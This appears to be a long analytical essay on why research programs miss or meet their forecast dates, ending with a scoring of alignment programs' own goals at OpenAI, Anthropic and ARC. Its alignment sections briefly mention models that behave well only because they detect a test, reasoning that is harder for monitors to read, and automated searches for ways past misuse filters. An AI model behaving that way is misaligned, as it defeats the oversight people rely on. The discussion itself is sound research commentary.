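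The Human Genome Project delivered its sequence early, but the forecasts of its medical benefits were much too optimistic. When President Clinton announced a first draft of the genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, expected genetic diagnosis of common diseases within ten years and new treatments about five years later. In 2010 Collins acknowledged that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Genetics has since led to valuable drugs, especially for some cancers and rare diseases, but for most common diseases doctors still make little use of a patient's genome.

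### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccine is a rare case of experts being too pessimistic about a date. In early March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the head of the US government's infectious disease institute, said that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Some vaccine researchers thought this absurdly optimistic, since the fastest new vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. British regulators authorized the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine nine months later, on December 2, 2020.

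Researchers developing COVID-19 vaccines had a long head start. From work on SARS and MERS, two related diseases, they knew which of the virus's proteins to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Other scientists had spent decades developing vaccines from messenger RNA, a molecule that gives cells instructions for making a protein. Most people's immune systems could also defeat the new virus, which is not true of HIV.

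The test of success was clear, since American regulators asked for a vaccine that prevented at least half of cases. The first two vaccines to report results prevented about 95 percent. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government spent more than $10 billion supporting six vaccines that used three technologies, and it paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. Merck abandoned two other candidates, and a messenger RNA vaccine from the German company CureVac was only 48 percent effective. A government that had relied on CureVac alone would probably have concluded that Fauci was too optimistic.

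Warp Speed missed its own target of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of that month, manufacturers had supplied less than a quarter of them.

### How close were the forecasts?

| Forecast or target | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material for an atomic bomb (MAUD Committee, 1941) | 2.5 years | 4 years | 1.6 |
| Atomic bombs (National Academy of Sciences, 1941) | 3–4 years | 3.7 years | 0.9–1.2 |
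| Monthly bomb production (Bush, 1942) | 2.5 years | About 2.6 years | About 1.0 |
| Moon landing by the end of 1967 (NASA's planning date, 1961) | 6.7 years | 8.2 years | 1.2 |
| Moon landing by the end of 1969 (Kennedy, 1961) | 8.6 years | 8.2 years | 0.95 |
| Smallpox eradication (1967) | 10 years | 10.8 years | 1.1 |
| Human genome (1990) | 15 years | 12.5 years | 0.8 |
| COVID-19 vaccine (Fauci, 2020) | 1–1.5 years | 0.75 years | 0.5–0.75 |

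Even among these successes, the British bomb forecast and NASA's first planning date were too early. If the table used the most hopeful early forecast for each program, the forecasts would look less accurate.

### What separates the hits from the misses?

People usually credit such successes to one of four advantages: scientists already understood the problem, the goal was clear, the program tried several approaches, or it had almost unlimited money. The next table shows how both the successes and the failures rate on each one. The ratings are rough judgments, and it is easy to call the science "known" after a program has worked.

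| Program | Known route to the goal | Clear test | Parallel approaches | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | Mostly | Yes | Several | Vast | About on time |
| Apollo | Mostly | Yes | Few | Vast | Met public date |
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Few | Modest | Ten months late |
| Human genome | Mostly | Mostly | Several | Moderate | Early |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Mostly | Yes | Many | Very large | Early |
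| AIDS vaccine | No | Yes | Many | Large | Missed |
| Fusion power | Partly | Yes | Several | Moderate | Missed |
| Cancer cure | No | No | Many | Large | Missed |
| Brain simulation | No | No | Few | Moderate | Missed |
| Polio eradication | Yes | Yes | Few | Large | Missed |

The clearest difference between programs that met their dates and those that missed them is that the first group already knew how to reach their goals. The exception is polio, which governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate by 2000. They had effective vaccines and have spent many billions of dollars, but the virus still circulates. Stopping it everywhere is harder than preventing it in one person, partly because most people who catch it have no symptoms, so health workers can't find every outbreak as they did with smallpox. Vaccinators have also had to work in war zones where armed groups sometimes attack them.

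Planners can also overestimate how much they know. In 1980 Congress declared that lack of money was holding fusion back more than technical barriers were, which implied that researchers already knew how to achieve it. A test less open to wishful thinking is whether anyone has already done the same thing on a smaller scale. Smallpox eradication and human genome sequencing would have passed, because whole continents had already eliminated smallpox and biologists had read the DNA of viruses. The AIDS vaccine predicted in 1984 and the brain simulation predicted in 2009 would have failed, because nobody had a partly effective vaccine or a working simulation of even a simple animal's brain. The atomic bomb would also have failed, even though the project succeeded, because nobody could build a small one first.

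All five successes had a fairly clear test, but so did fusion, AIDS vaccines and computer chess. A clear test makes it harder to hide a failure, and it probably helps managers notice that they are behind, as Mueller did. It also makes a program that meets its date more likely to end up on a list of successes, because a program with a vague goal rarely gets credit.

Trying several approaches helps most when they can fail for different reasons. If three approaches each have an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. But suppose all three also depend on the same assumption, which has only a 30 percent chance of being true. The chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.875, or about 26 percent, and adding more approaches that rely on that assumption cannot raise it above 30 percent. AIDS vaccine researchers tested many candidates, but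 nearly all of them depended on the same unknown, which was how to produce an immune response that protects against HIV.

The most famous evidence that money helps programs meet their dates comes from the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output at its peak, while federal energy research never took more than 0.1 percent, according to Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* notes that people generally regard the energy programs of the 1970s as less successful. In 1973, President Nixon invoked both earlier projects when he called for the country to be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980, a date it missed by decades.

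But the energy programs also had a harder kind of goal. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who note that the bomb and the Moon landing each had only one customer, the government. New energy technology succeeds only if millions of people and companies choose to buy it. Smallpox eradication also needed the cooperation of millions of people, and it succeeded on a small budget, so a program can succeed without vast funding or a single customer.

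The wartime race to build an atomic bomb gives a better comparison, because the countries involved had the same goal and mostly the same science. Ord notes that all five major powers he considers (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan) worked on nuclear weapons, and only the United States, with British help, had one by 1945. German scientists had discovered fission, but they measured graphite's properties wrongly and rejected it as a reactor material. That left them dependent on scarce heavy water, which the Allies kept destroying. The Americans could afford to pursue both materials. They also had many of Europe's best physicists, who had fled the Nazis, and no enemy was bombing their factories, so money doesn't fully explain their success.

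Money seems to help most once the remaining work is mainly construction. About two thirds of the Manhattan Project's spending went on building its facilities, and only 8 percent on scientific work. Its managers could save time by paying to build three plants at once, but more money would not have helped NASA solve the lander's technical problems faster.

Ten famous cases can't establish which combination of advantages is enough. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, more than there are programs in the table, so anyone who already knows the outcomes can find a rule that fits them. A fair test would rate many programs, including obscure ones, on their first day and then wait to see which met their dates.

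## Why do programs overestimate their chances?

Researchers may misjudge their own work, or overstate its prospects to win money. Funders may pick the proposals whose estimates happen to be too high. A plan may also be unlikely to succeed even when each of its steps is likely to. These causes can operate together, but each calls for a different correction. Forecasters can use the record of similar programs to correct a forecast without knowing why it was wrong, but they need to know why to decide whether the same correction suits a new case.

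### Misjudging one's own work

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports the best-known experiments on the planning fallacy. The researchers asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honors thesis to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it. The 33 who eventually submitted had expected to take 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a delay factor of 1.6. Only 30 percent of all 37 students met their predicted date. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met that date.

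In another experiment, 78 students said every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7 percent were about past projects, and 3 percent were about what might go wrong. They could remember being late before, but they blamed it on more temporary and more specific causes than they gave for a friend's lateness. Someone who blames a wasted weekend on visiting in-laws will expect to get a lot done next weekend, when the in-laws are away. The leader of a research program can likewise blame a delay on a broken magnet or a slow supplier and expect the next stage to go faster.

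Buehler and colleagues then tried to make students use their past experience in their predictions. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish the new assignment if they followed their usual pattern, and described how they might end up finishing that late.

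| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Connected the past to the new task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference to the students' predictions, which fits the story of Kahneman's curriculum team, who heard the record of similar teams and carried on. Connecting the past to the new task removed the students' optimistic bias, but it didn't make their individual predictions more accurate, because they were now too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. So a program's leaders should work out what date the record implies before they give their own, and anyone using the corrected date should still expect it to be wrong by a wide margin.

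Outsiders' forecasts aren't always accurate either. Observers overestimated how long the students would take, and the cancer specialists who judged other people's trials were also slightly too pessimistic.

These were small tasks that one person could finish alone, and most of them had deadlines. In a further experiment, students had an average of 12.9 days before their academic projects were due. On average, they expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0, so the deadline predicted when they would finish much better than their own plans did. Most research programs can't rely on deadlines in this way, because setting a deadline doesn't ensure a discovery such as a vaccine as it can the completion of a student's essay.

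### Overstating on purpose

Some forecasters know their cost estimates are too low. When a San Francisco transit terminal ran about $300 million over budget in 2013, former mayor Willie Brown wrote in a newspaper column that everyone involved had always known the first estimate was far below the real cost. Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, quotes Brown's explanation that "the first budget is really just a down payment".

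Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that the underestimates were best explained by "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying" and couldn't be explained by error. They reasoned that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as estimators learned from them. But nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and overruns had not shrunk in 70 years.

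One-sided errors and a failure to learn from past delays do not by themselves prove deliberate understatement, since the Waterloo students showed both although they had no budget to win. According to a commentary written in Access Magazine soon after the study appeared, some people do falsify numbers, but professionals more commonly promote low costs while sincerely believing themselves honest. Confessions like Brown's show that deliberate understatement happens, but not how often.

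A better way to tell a lie from a mistake is to change the forecaster's incentives and see whether the forecast changes. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the whole purpose of an experiment was to check the accuracy of their predictions, and told others only that it was about student activities. On average, the students were 74 percent sure of finishing their academic projects by the time they predicted, but they finished only 37 percent of them by then. Both groups were equally optimistic, so the error seems to have been sincere.

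Evidence from clinical trials suggests that researchers may overstate their chances in order to get funding, and may also sincerely overestimate them. In a survey that had no effect on funding, investigators were less hopeful than their trial protocols implied, but they were still too optimistic.

Internal documents can also help show what a program's director expects. If a director promises a working prototype in five years but signs a ten-year lease on the laboratory, the lease is probably the better forecast. Flyvbjerg has also proposed that deception becomes more likely as the political stakes rise. According to Sightline, his graph of this is more illustrative than scientific, but if he is right, forecasts that accompany a large funding request deserve less trust than those made afterward.

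The economist Albert Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, described two ways promoters make a hard project look easy. He called the first pseudo-imitation. For years after the Second World War, promoters of dams in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Iran and India presented each river scheme as a copy of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a successful American one, although the rivers had little in common. He called the second the pseudo-comprehensive program. A 1951 report on Uruguayan farming recommended everything from fences and tree planting to irrigation and better price policies. Hirschman thought the long list hid the experts' ignorance, because they would have proposed something much narrower if they had known the cure. It also gave them an excuse if the plan failed, since nobody could carry out every recommendation. The leaders of a research program with a dozen loosely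 connected lines of work aren't necessarily hiding anything, but they should be able to explain which lines the goal depends on.

Reminding people of past results won't correct a forecast they already know to be false. Funders can instead get a forecast from someone with nothing to gain, or make later funding depend on meeting earlier forecasts. Discounting every claim by the same proportion penalizes honest applicants. If a funder halves all stated probabilities, an honest applicant who says 60 percent is given a 30 percent chance, while one who exaggerates the same prospects to 100 percent is given a 50 percent chance.

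### Choosing the most hopeful estimate

Funders can be disappointed even when every applicant is honest and unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. In their simplest example, which the reference page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will on average get 0.85 less than estimated.

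Real proposals differ in merit, so suppose a funder receives ten whose true merits follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate equals the true merit plus an independent error that follows the same curve, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest estimate therefore averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18.

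Merit and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any high estimate. The winner's true merit therefore averages about 1.09, half of what the funder expected. Choosing the top proposal is still the right decision, because one picked at random would have an expected merit of zero. But a funder who believes the estimate will overestimate the winner's merit by about 1.09 on average, even though nobody is at fault.

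| Proposals | Standard deviation of errors | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true merit | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Disappointment grows with the number of competitors, and grows quickly as estimates become less reliable. Both are bad news for ambitious research, where many teams compete and nobody can estimate well. On the other hand, the problem shrinks when the true merits lie far apart, because then the best proposal usually wins on merit. (The original paper's figures for this effect were wrong because of a mistake in a simulation. The corrected ones in Smith and Winkler (2007) show the same pattern.)

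Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Like Kahneman and Tversky's correction, it pulls each estimate toward the class average, and pulls unreliable estimates further. In the example, the funder should multiply each estimate by 1/(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of its errors. This can reverse the ranking of two proposals. An ambitious project estimated at 2.0 with *s* = 2 has an expected merit of 2.0/5, or 0.4, while a modest one estimated at 1.0 with *s* = 0.5 has 1.0/1.25, or 0.8.

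Looking at the rejected proposals would separate selection from bias. If selection explained all of the overestimation, the ten estimates would be right on average, and the nine rejected proposals would have turned out slightly better than estimated. Funders rarely find out, because most rejected proposals never go ahead. But selection can't explain the Waterloo thesis forecasts, since nobody had chosen those students for predicting early dates.

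### Multiplying the steps

A program usually succeeds only if several steps all work. If there are five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the program's chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Leaders may therefore be wrong to expect success even if their confidence in each step is justified.

People seem to misjudge such chains. In an experiment from the early 1970s, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. The first was drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red, returning the marble each time. The second was drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred the first bet, although it had a 48 percent chance of winning and the second had a 50 percent chance.

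The obvious correction is to list the steps a program must complete and multiply their probabilities, but this can make the estimate too low. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, which multiplies to about 2 percent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74 percent, and he won the nomination.

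Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about rationality and AI, identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate the probability of each stage of a plan. They forget to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, which would be evidence that the later stages will succeed too. They overlook alternative routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. And they hesitate to give any stage a probability like 95 percent because it sounds overconfident.

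The first mistake can matter a lot. Suppose a research problem takes five steps and is equally likely to be tractable or stubborn. Each step has a 95 percent chance of success if the problem is tractable and a 65 percent chance if it is stubborn. At the start, then, each step has an 80 percent chance. Multiplying those chances together gives 33 percent for all five steps, but the correct figure is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.65⁵, or about 44 percent. A team that has completed four steps probably has a tractable problem, and its chance of completing the fifth is about 90 percent.

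Alternative routes can matter even more. If each of the original five steps has a backup that works half the time when the first method fails, each step's chance of success rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the program's rises from 33 to 59 percent. Bar-Hillel's subjects also undervalued bets that gave them several chances to win.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is still a valid method, and several readers objected to calling it a fallacy. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and one reader concluded that he hadn't made any of the mistakes. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that a body would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If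 that did happen, the reader argued, something surprising must have gone right for cryonics, and it is very hard to adjust every later probability for a surprise that hasn't happened yet. A third reader, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time.

The product of the steps' probabilities is most useful when compared with a base rate. If the product is 33 percent and about 33 percent of similar programs succeeded, the two estimates support each other. If only 5 percent succeeded, the planners have probably left out a step. If most succeeded, they have probably missed an alternative route or set the conditional probabilities too low.

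### Can overconfidence be useful?

Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulties could do good. One of his main examples was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to pulp bamboo from nearby forests. Some years later the bamboo, which flowers only once every 50 to 70 years, flowered and died. It had supplied about 85 percent of the mill's raw material. In response, the managers imported pulp, bought bamboo from villages across the region and began testing faster-growing plants.

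Hirschman argued that the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble, because they would have underestimated their ability to deal with it. People underestimate their creativity because they can't count on ideas they haven't had yet. If they also underestimate the difficulties, the two errors can cancel out and lead them to attempt something worthwhile. Hirschman called this the hiding hand. It works only if the difficulties appear after people have committed too much money and prestige to give up easily.

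If this is true in any field, it should be true in research, because research depends on ideas nobody has had yet. The Webb telescope may be an example, although nobody knows whether Congress would have refused to fund it had it known the true cost.

Hirschman drew his hiding hand principle from only 11 projects, and privately admitted that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes. Flyvbjerg tested it on 2,062 infrastructure projects. He reasoned that if the hiding hand were typical, benefits should exceed their estimates by more than costs do. Instead, costs averaged 1.39 times their estimates and benefits only 0.90 times. The 327 projects with figures for both gave a similar result. The hiding hand appeared in about one project in five, including Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45 percent above the estimate and benefits 90 percent above. The Karnaphuli mill is weak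 support for the idea, since it lost money throughout the 1970s.

In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) objected that this test ignores most of what Hirschman cared about, including unintended effects and benefits over a project's whole life. Flyvbjerg had measured benefits mainly by use in the first year. Ika instead examined 161 projects funded by the World Bank and found the hiding hand in 13 percent and the planning fallacy in 3 percent.

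Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that Ika had relied on supervisors' recollections of how well their own projects had gone. The supervisors answered on a seven-point scale, and Ika counted four of the seven points as success, so even random answers would have counted as success more often than not. Flyvbjerg also cited a review of transport projects which found that wider economic effects, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 percent to the benefits. Adding 20 percent would raise his average for benefits from 0.90 to 1.08, still well below the 1.39 for costs.

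Flyvbjerg is more convincing about what is typical, but his test doesn't show whether a project was worth doing. Suppose planners expect a road to cost $100 million and bring $200 million in benefits, but it costs $140 million and brings $180 million. Under his test, the road is evidence against the hiding hand, even though its benefits exceed its cost by $40 million.

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, dealt with both problems for 43 dams. They estimated each dam's benefits over 40 years from the cost of the fossil fuel plants it replaced, and checked whether these exceeded the dam's costs. Fourteen dams (33 percent) ran well over budget but were still worth building, and together they gained $11.3 billion. Another nine (21 percent) ran over budget and were not worth building, losing a total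 of $2.3 billion.

These dams show that a project can go over budget and still be worthwhile, but they are weaker evidence that ignorance of the costs helps. Some of the benefit could come from higher fuel prices rather than the managers' creativity. And a planner who had correctly foreseen both the costs and the benefits would have approved all 14 successful dams and rejected the 9 failures. Ignorance helps only if planners would otherwise estimate the costs accurately but underestimate the benefits. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins therefore warn against raising cost estimates to match past overruns without also adjusting benefit estimates, because this would eliminate many good projects.

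Hirschman's argument is also about whether to start a project, and gives other people no reason to rely on the project's forecast. The paper mill could import pulp when its bamboo died, but a printer who had promised schoolbooks based on the mill's original schedule would have had to find paper elsewhere.

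## How have alignment programs' own forecasts turned out?

Alignment programs have made few forecasts that anyone can check. Most of those with deadlines come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Nearly all were made in 2023 or later, so several deadlines haven't arrived yet. Some older programs gave no dates but later published frank accounts of how their work had gone.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

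In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to align superintelligent AI (systems much smarter than people) within four years. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, and Jan Leike, who ran the company's alignment research. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. They said they might fail but were optimistic. They would count a solution as a success only if they could convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it worked, though they didn't say how many had to agree.

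OpenAI promised to give the team, over the four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had existed for about ten months. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised share.

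Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing power would have shrunk, because the 20 percent applied to what the company had in mid-2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the same chips would make up 1.25 percent of it by July 2027, after four doublings.

The team's research had some success. In its best-known experiment, published in December 2023, it used a small model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to label training examples for the much stronger GPT-4. This was a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor on language tasks, typically reaching a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method worked less well for predicting which answers people would prefer, which is closer to what alignment needs. Ten months of work on one part of the problem can't show whether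 the whole plan would have succeeded.

OpenAI's forecast resembles the fusion plan of 1976, whose dates depended on funding the program never received. But the fusion planners warned that other people would decide their funding, whereas OpenAI both set the goal and controlled the computing power. OpenAI was partly predicting its own priorities, and that part of the forecast was wrong within a year. Meeting the 2027 date depended on the team surviving as well as on its science working.

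The goal could technically still be met, since the deadline is July 2027, OpenAI still employs alignment researchers, and another group could also solve the problem. But with seven months left, nobody has produced a solution that convinces the field.

### Understanding models from the inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. If it succeeded, developers could catch a model that behaved well only because it had detected a test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped the field would succeed before AI systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

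Amodei's essay contained a forecast as well as that target. He would bet strongly that researchers could build something like an MRI scanner for AI, able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, the scanner might come years after the systems it was supposed to check, so he wanted the field to move faster.

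The 2027 target will be hard to score because it could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and because nobody can count the problems that every method has missed. A fair test might have one team hide problems in several models and another team look for them. Researchers have already run exercises like this, but planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arose in ordinary training.

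Other interpretability researchers have changed their aims since Amodei's essay. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". They now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and that suit their skills, and they check their progress with experiments. The team was already disappointed with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which seem to match a single concept. Earlier in 2025, it had reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at spotting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns to separate two sets of examples.

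Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. It now favors work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

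The change came partly because the need has become more urgent. Developers have caught many problems by reading models' written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Neither team engaged in goal substitution, since both announced the change openly and neither counted it as success. Amodei's target may also still be met despite the changes. Monitors might detect most problems in a model that nobody fully understands, just as a doctor can detect most tumors without knowing how every cell works. Anthropic may even have improved its chances of meeting the target by concentrating on practical tools. But if those tools are not reliable enough to be a primary defense in December 2026,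 Anthropic will have at most about a year to make them so.

### The case for full understanding

Some researchers still think a complete explanation of how models work is worth pursuing. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the approach was still viable. He expects that misbehavior suppressed without finding its cause will return in another form, as software bugs often do. He and his colleagues had trained small models with most of the connections set to zero, which made the parts responsible for simple tasks small enough for people to trace. They have not yet shown that this works for models as large as the ones companies sell.

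The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in California, has a different reason, which is that some failures could be too rare for ordinary tests to find but common enough to cause a disaster. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every million uses. If testers try it on 100,000 random inputs, they have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even three million clean tests would give only 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below one in a million. A model used billions of times would need far more tests. A model that recognized the tests could also pass them all.

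*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the center hopes to avoid this problem. Researchers would record the structure a model acquires during training and use it to calculate how often the model will fail catastrophically, without needing to observe a failure. They would then train the model to lower the calculated rate. The center has been developing methods to make such estimates at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computing. Winer says the work has sped up over the past 15 months but gives no date for completing it.

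If the method worked, it would provide a kind of evidence that the practical tools can't. But two of the largest teams that tried to reverse-engineer models have turned to other work. Full understanding seems worth funding, but it looks too unlikely for someone planning around a date to depend on it.

### Anthropic's published goals

Anthropic provides the best public record of its own forecasts of any alignment program. Since February 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has listed alignment, security and policy goals with target dates, and for several of them the company has also stated how confident it is. It keeps the original wording of finished and changed goals in an archive, *Previous goals*, so outsiders can compare that wording with the results.

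| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three long-term security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Two under way by April 2 |
| Write a report on retaining customers' data | April 1, 2026 | High | Met on March 29 |
| List what an isolated network would require | May 15, 2026 | Not given | Postponed to September 30, then broadly met |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Not given | Recorded as met on July 8 |
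| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Not given | Met, but renamed |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Reworded on July 10, partly met, retired on October 19 |
| Automate the search for ways around safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Propose a policy on independent evaluators | December 15, 2026 | – | Open |
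| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | – | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | January 1, 2027 | – | Open |
| Propose a policy on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | – | Open |
| Make broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | – | Open, expanded in October |

Anthropic delivered most of what it had planned, roughly when it had planned to. Of the seven closed goals, it clearly met three by their first target dates and recorded two others as met within a week of theirs. By comparison, only 13 percent of the clinical trials in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues finished on time, but those trials took much longer to complete than Anthropic's goals, several of which only required staff to write a document or begin a project. Anthropic also judged its own results.

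Anthropic uses filters to stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. One of its research goals was an automated system that could match everything those outsiders had found, though it had warned that progress might be hard to predict. In a comparison using eight questions and three generations of filters, the system did at least as well as the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and better in 23. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

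Anthropic met this goal 229 days after setting it, instead of the planned 316, a delay factor of 0.7. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the original goal also mentioned chemical ones. The success is also weak evidence about alignment, because the filters protect against people who misuse a model, not against a model with aims of its own. A research goal of this kind gets easier as AI becomes more capable, but checking whether an AI can be trusted may not.

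Schedules can slip because other work takes priority, as happened with the postponed security goal. On April 2 Anthropic gave itself 43 days to list what it would need to run its work on isolated networks. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to September 30 so that the same people could work on broader security improvements first. Measured from April 2, the list took up to 4.2 times as long as planned. (For a while Anthropic also mistakenly displayed the new deadline as September 15.) The decision was probably sensible, but a customer who had planned around the original May 15 deadline would have had to wait.

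Anthropic also renamed its "provable inference" project "inference verification". The original goal was to build a prototype that could "reliably, provably" tie a model's output to a particular set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic built a prototype that checks where outputs came from and now runs on Anthropic's own systems. The company says the old name implied a narrower method than the job requires. That may be right, but a check can be useful without being a proof, so whether Anthropic met the original goal depends on how strictly one reads "provably".

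### The alignment goal

The roadmap listed only one goal under alignment, and it concerned Claude's constitution, a public document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic planned to keep the public version current, check a representative sample of its training data against it, and test its models for signs of misalignment. The tests would use interpretability methods and include attempts to break the company's own arguments that its models were safe, for example by checking whether its methods could catch a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

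In July Anthropic reworded its promise to update the public version of its constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The 90 days now begin when it deploys a model trained on the updated document, publicly or internally. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can give the company more time, since months may pass between revising the document and deploying a model trained on it.

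When Anthropic retired the goal in October, it reported that it had kept the constitution up to date and that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. It had tested its safety arguments, but less extensively than intended. Its review of training data had found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic had stopped running the review routinely. It said it needed more time to consider which alignment goals would be most effective. As of October 19, the roadmap had no replacement goal.

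Anthropic had "high confidence" in the parts of the assessment that didn't involve interpretability, but fell short on one of them. The interpretability parts, in which it had only "moderate confidence", seem to have gone well.

Anyone who wants to score these statements has to turn the words into numbers. One can split the constitution goal into the three parts that had their own confidence levels: the updates and data review (moderate), the tests without interpretability (high), and the interpretability work (moderate). Together with the other goals in the table, that gives three statements with high confidence and three with moderate confidence. On a strict reading, two of each came true. If "high" means 90 percent and "moderate" means 60 percent, the Brier score is

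(2 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 0.36) / 6 ≈ 0.25,

the same as saying 50 percent every time. But if a more lenient judge forgives the shortfall in testing, the score improves to about 0.12. With six statements, a single judgment call can make a forecaster look either uninformative or rather good.

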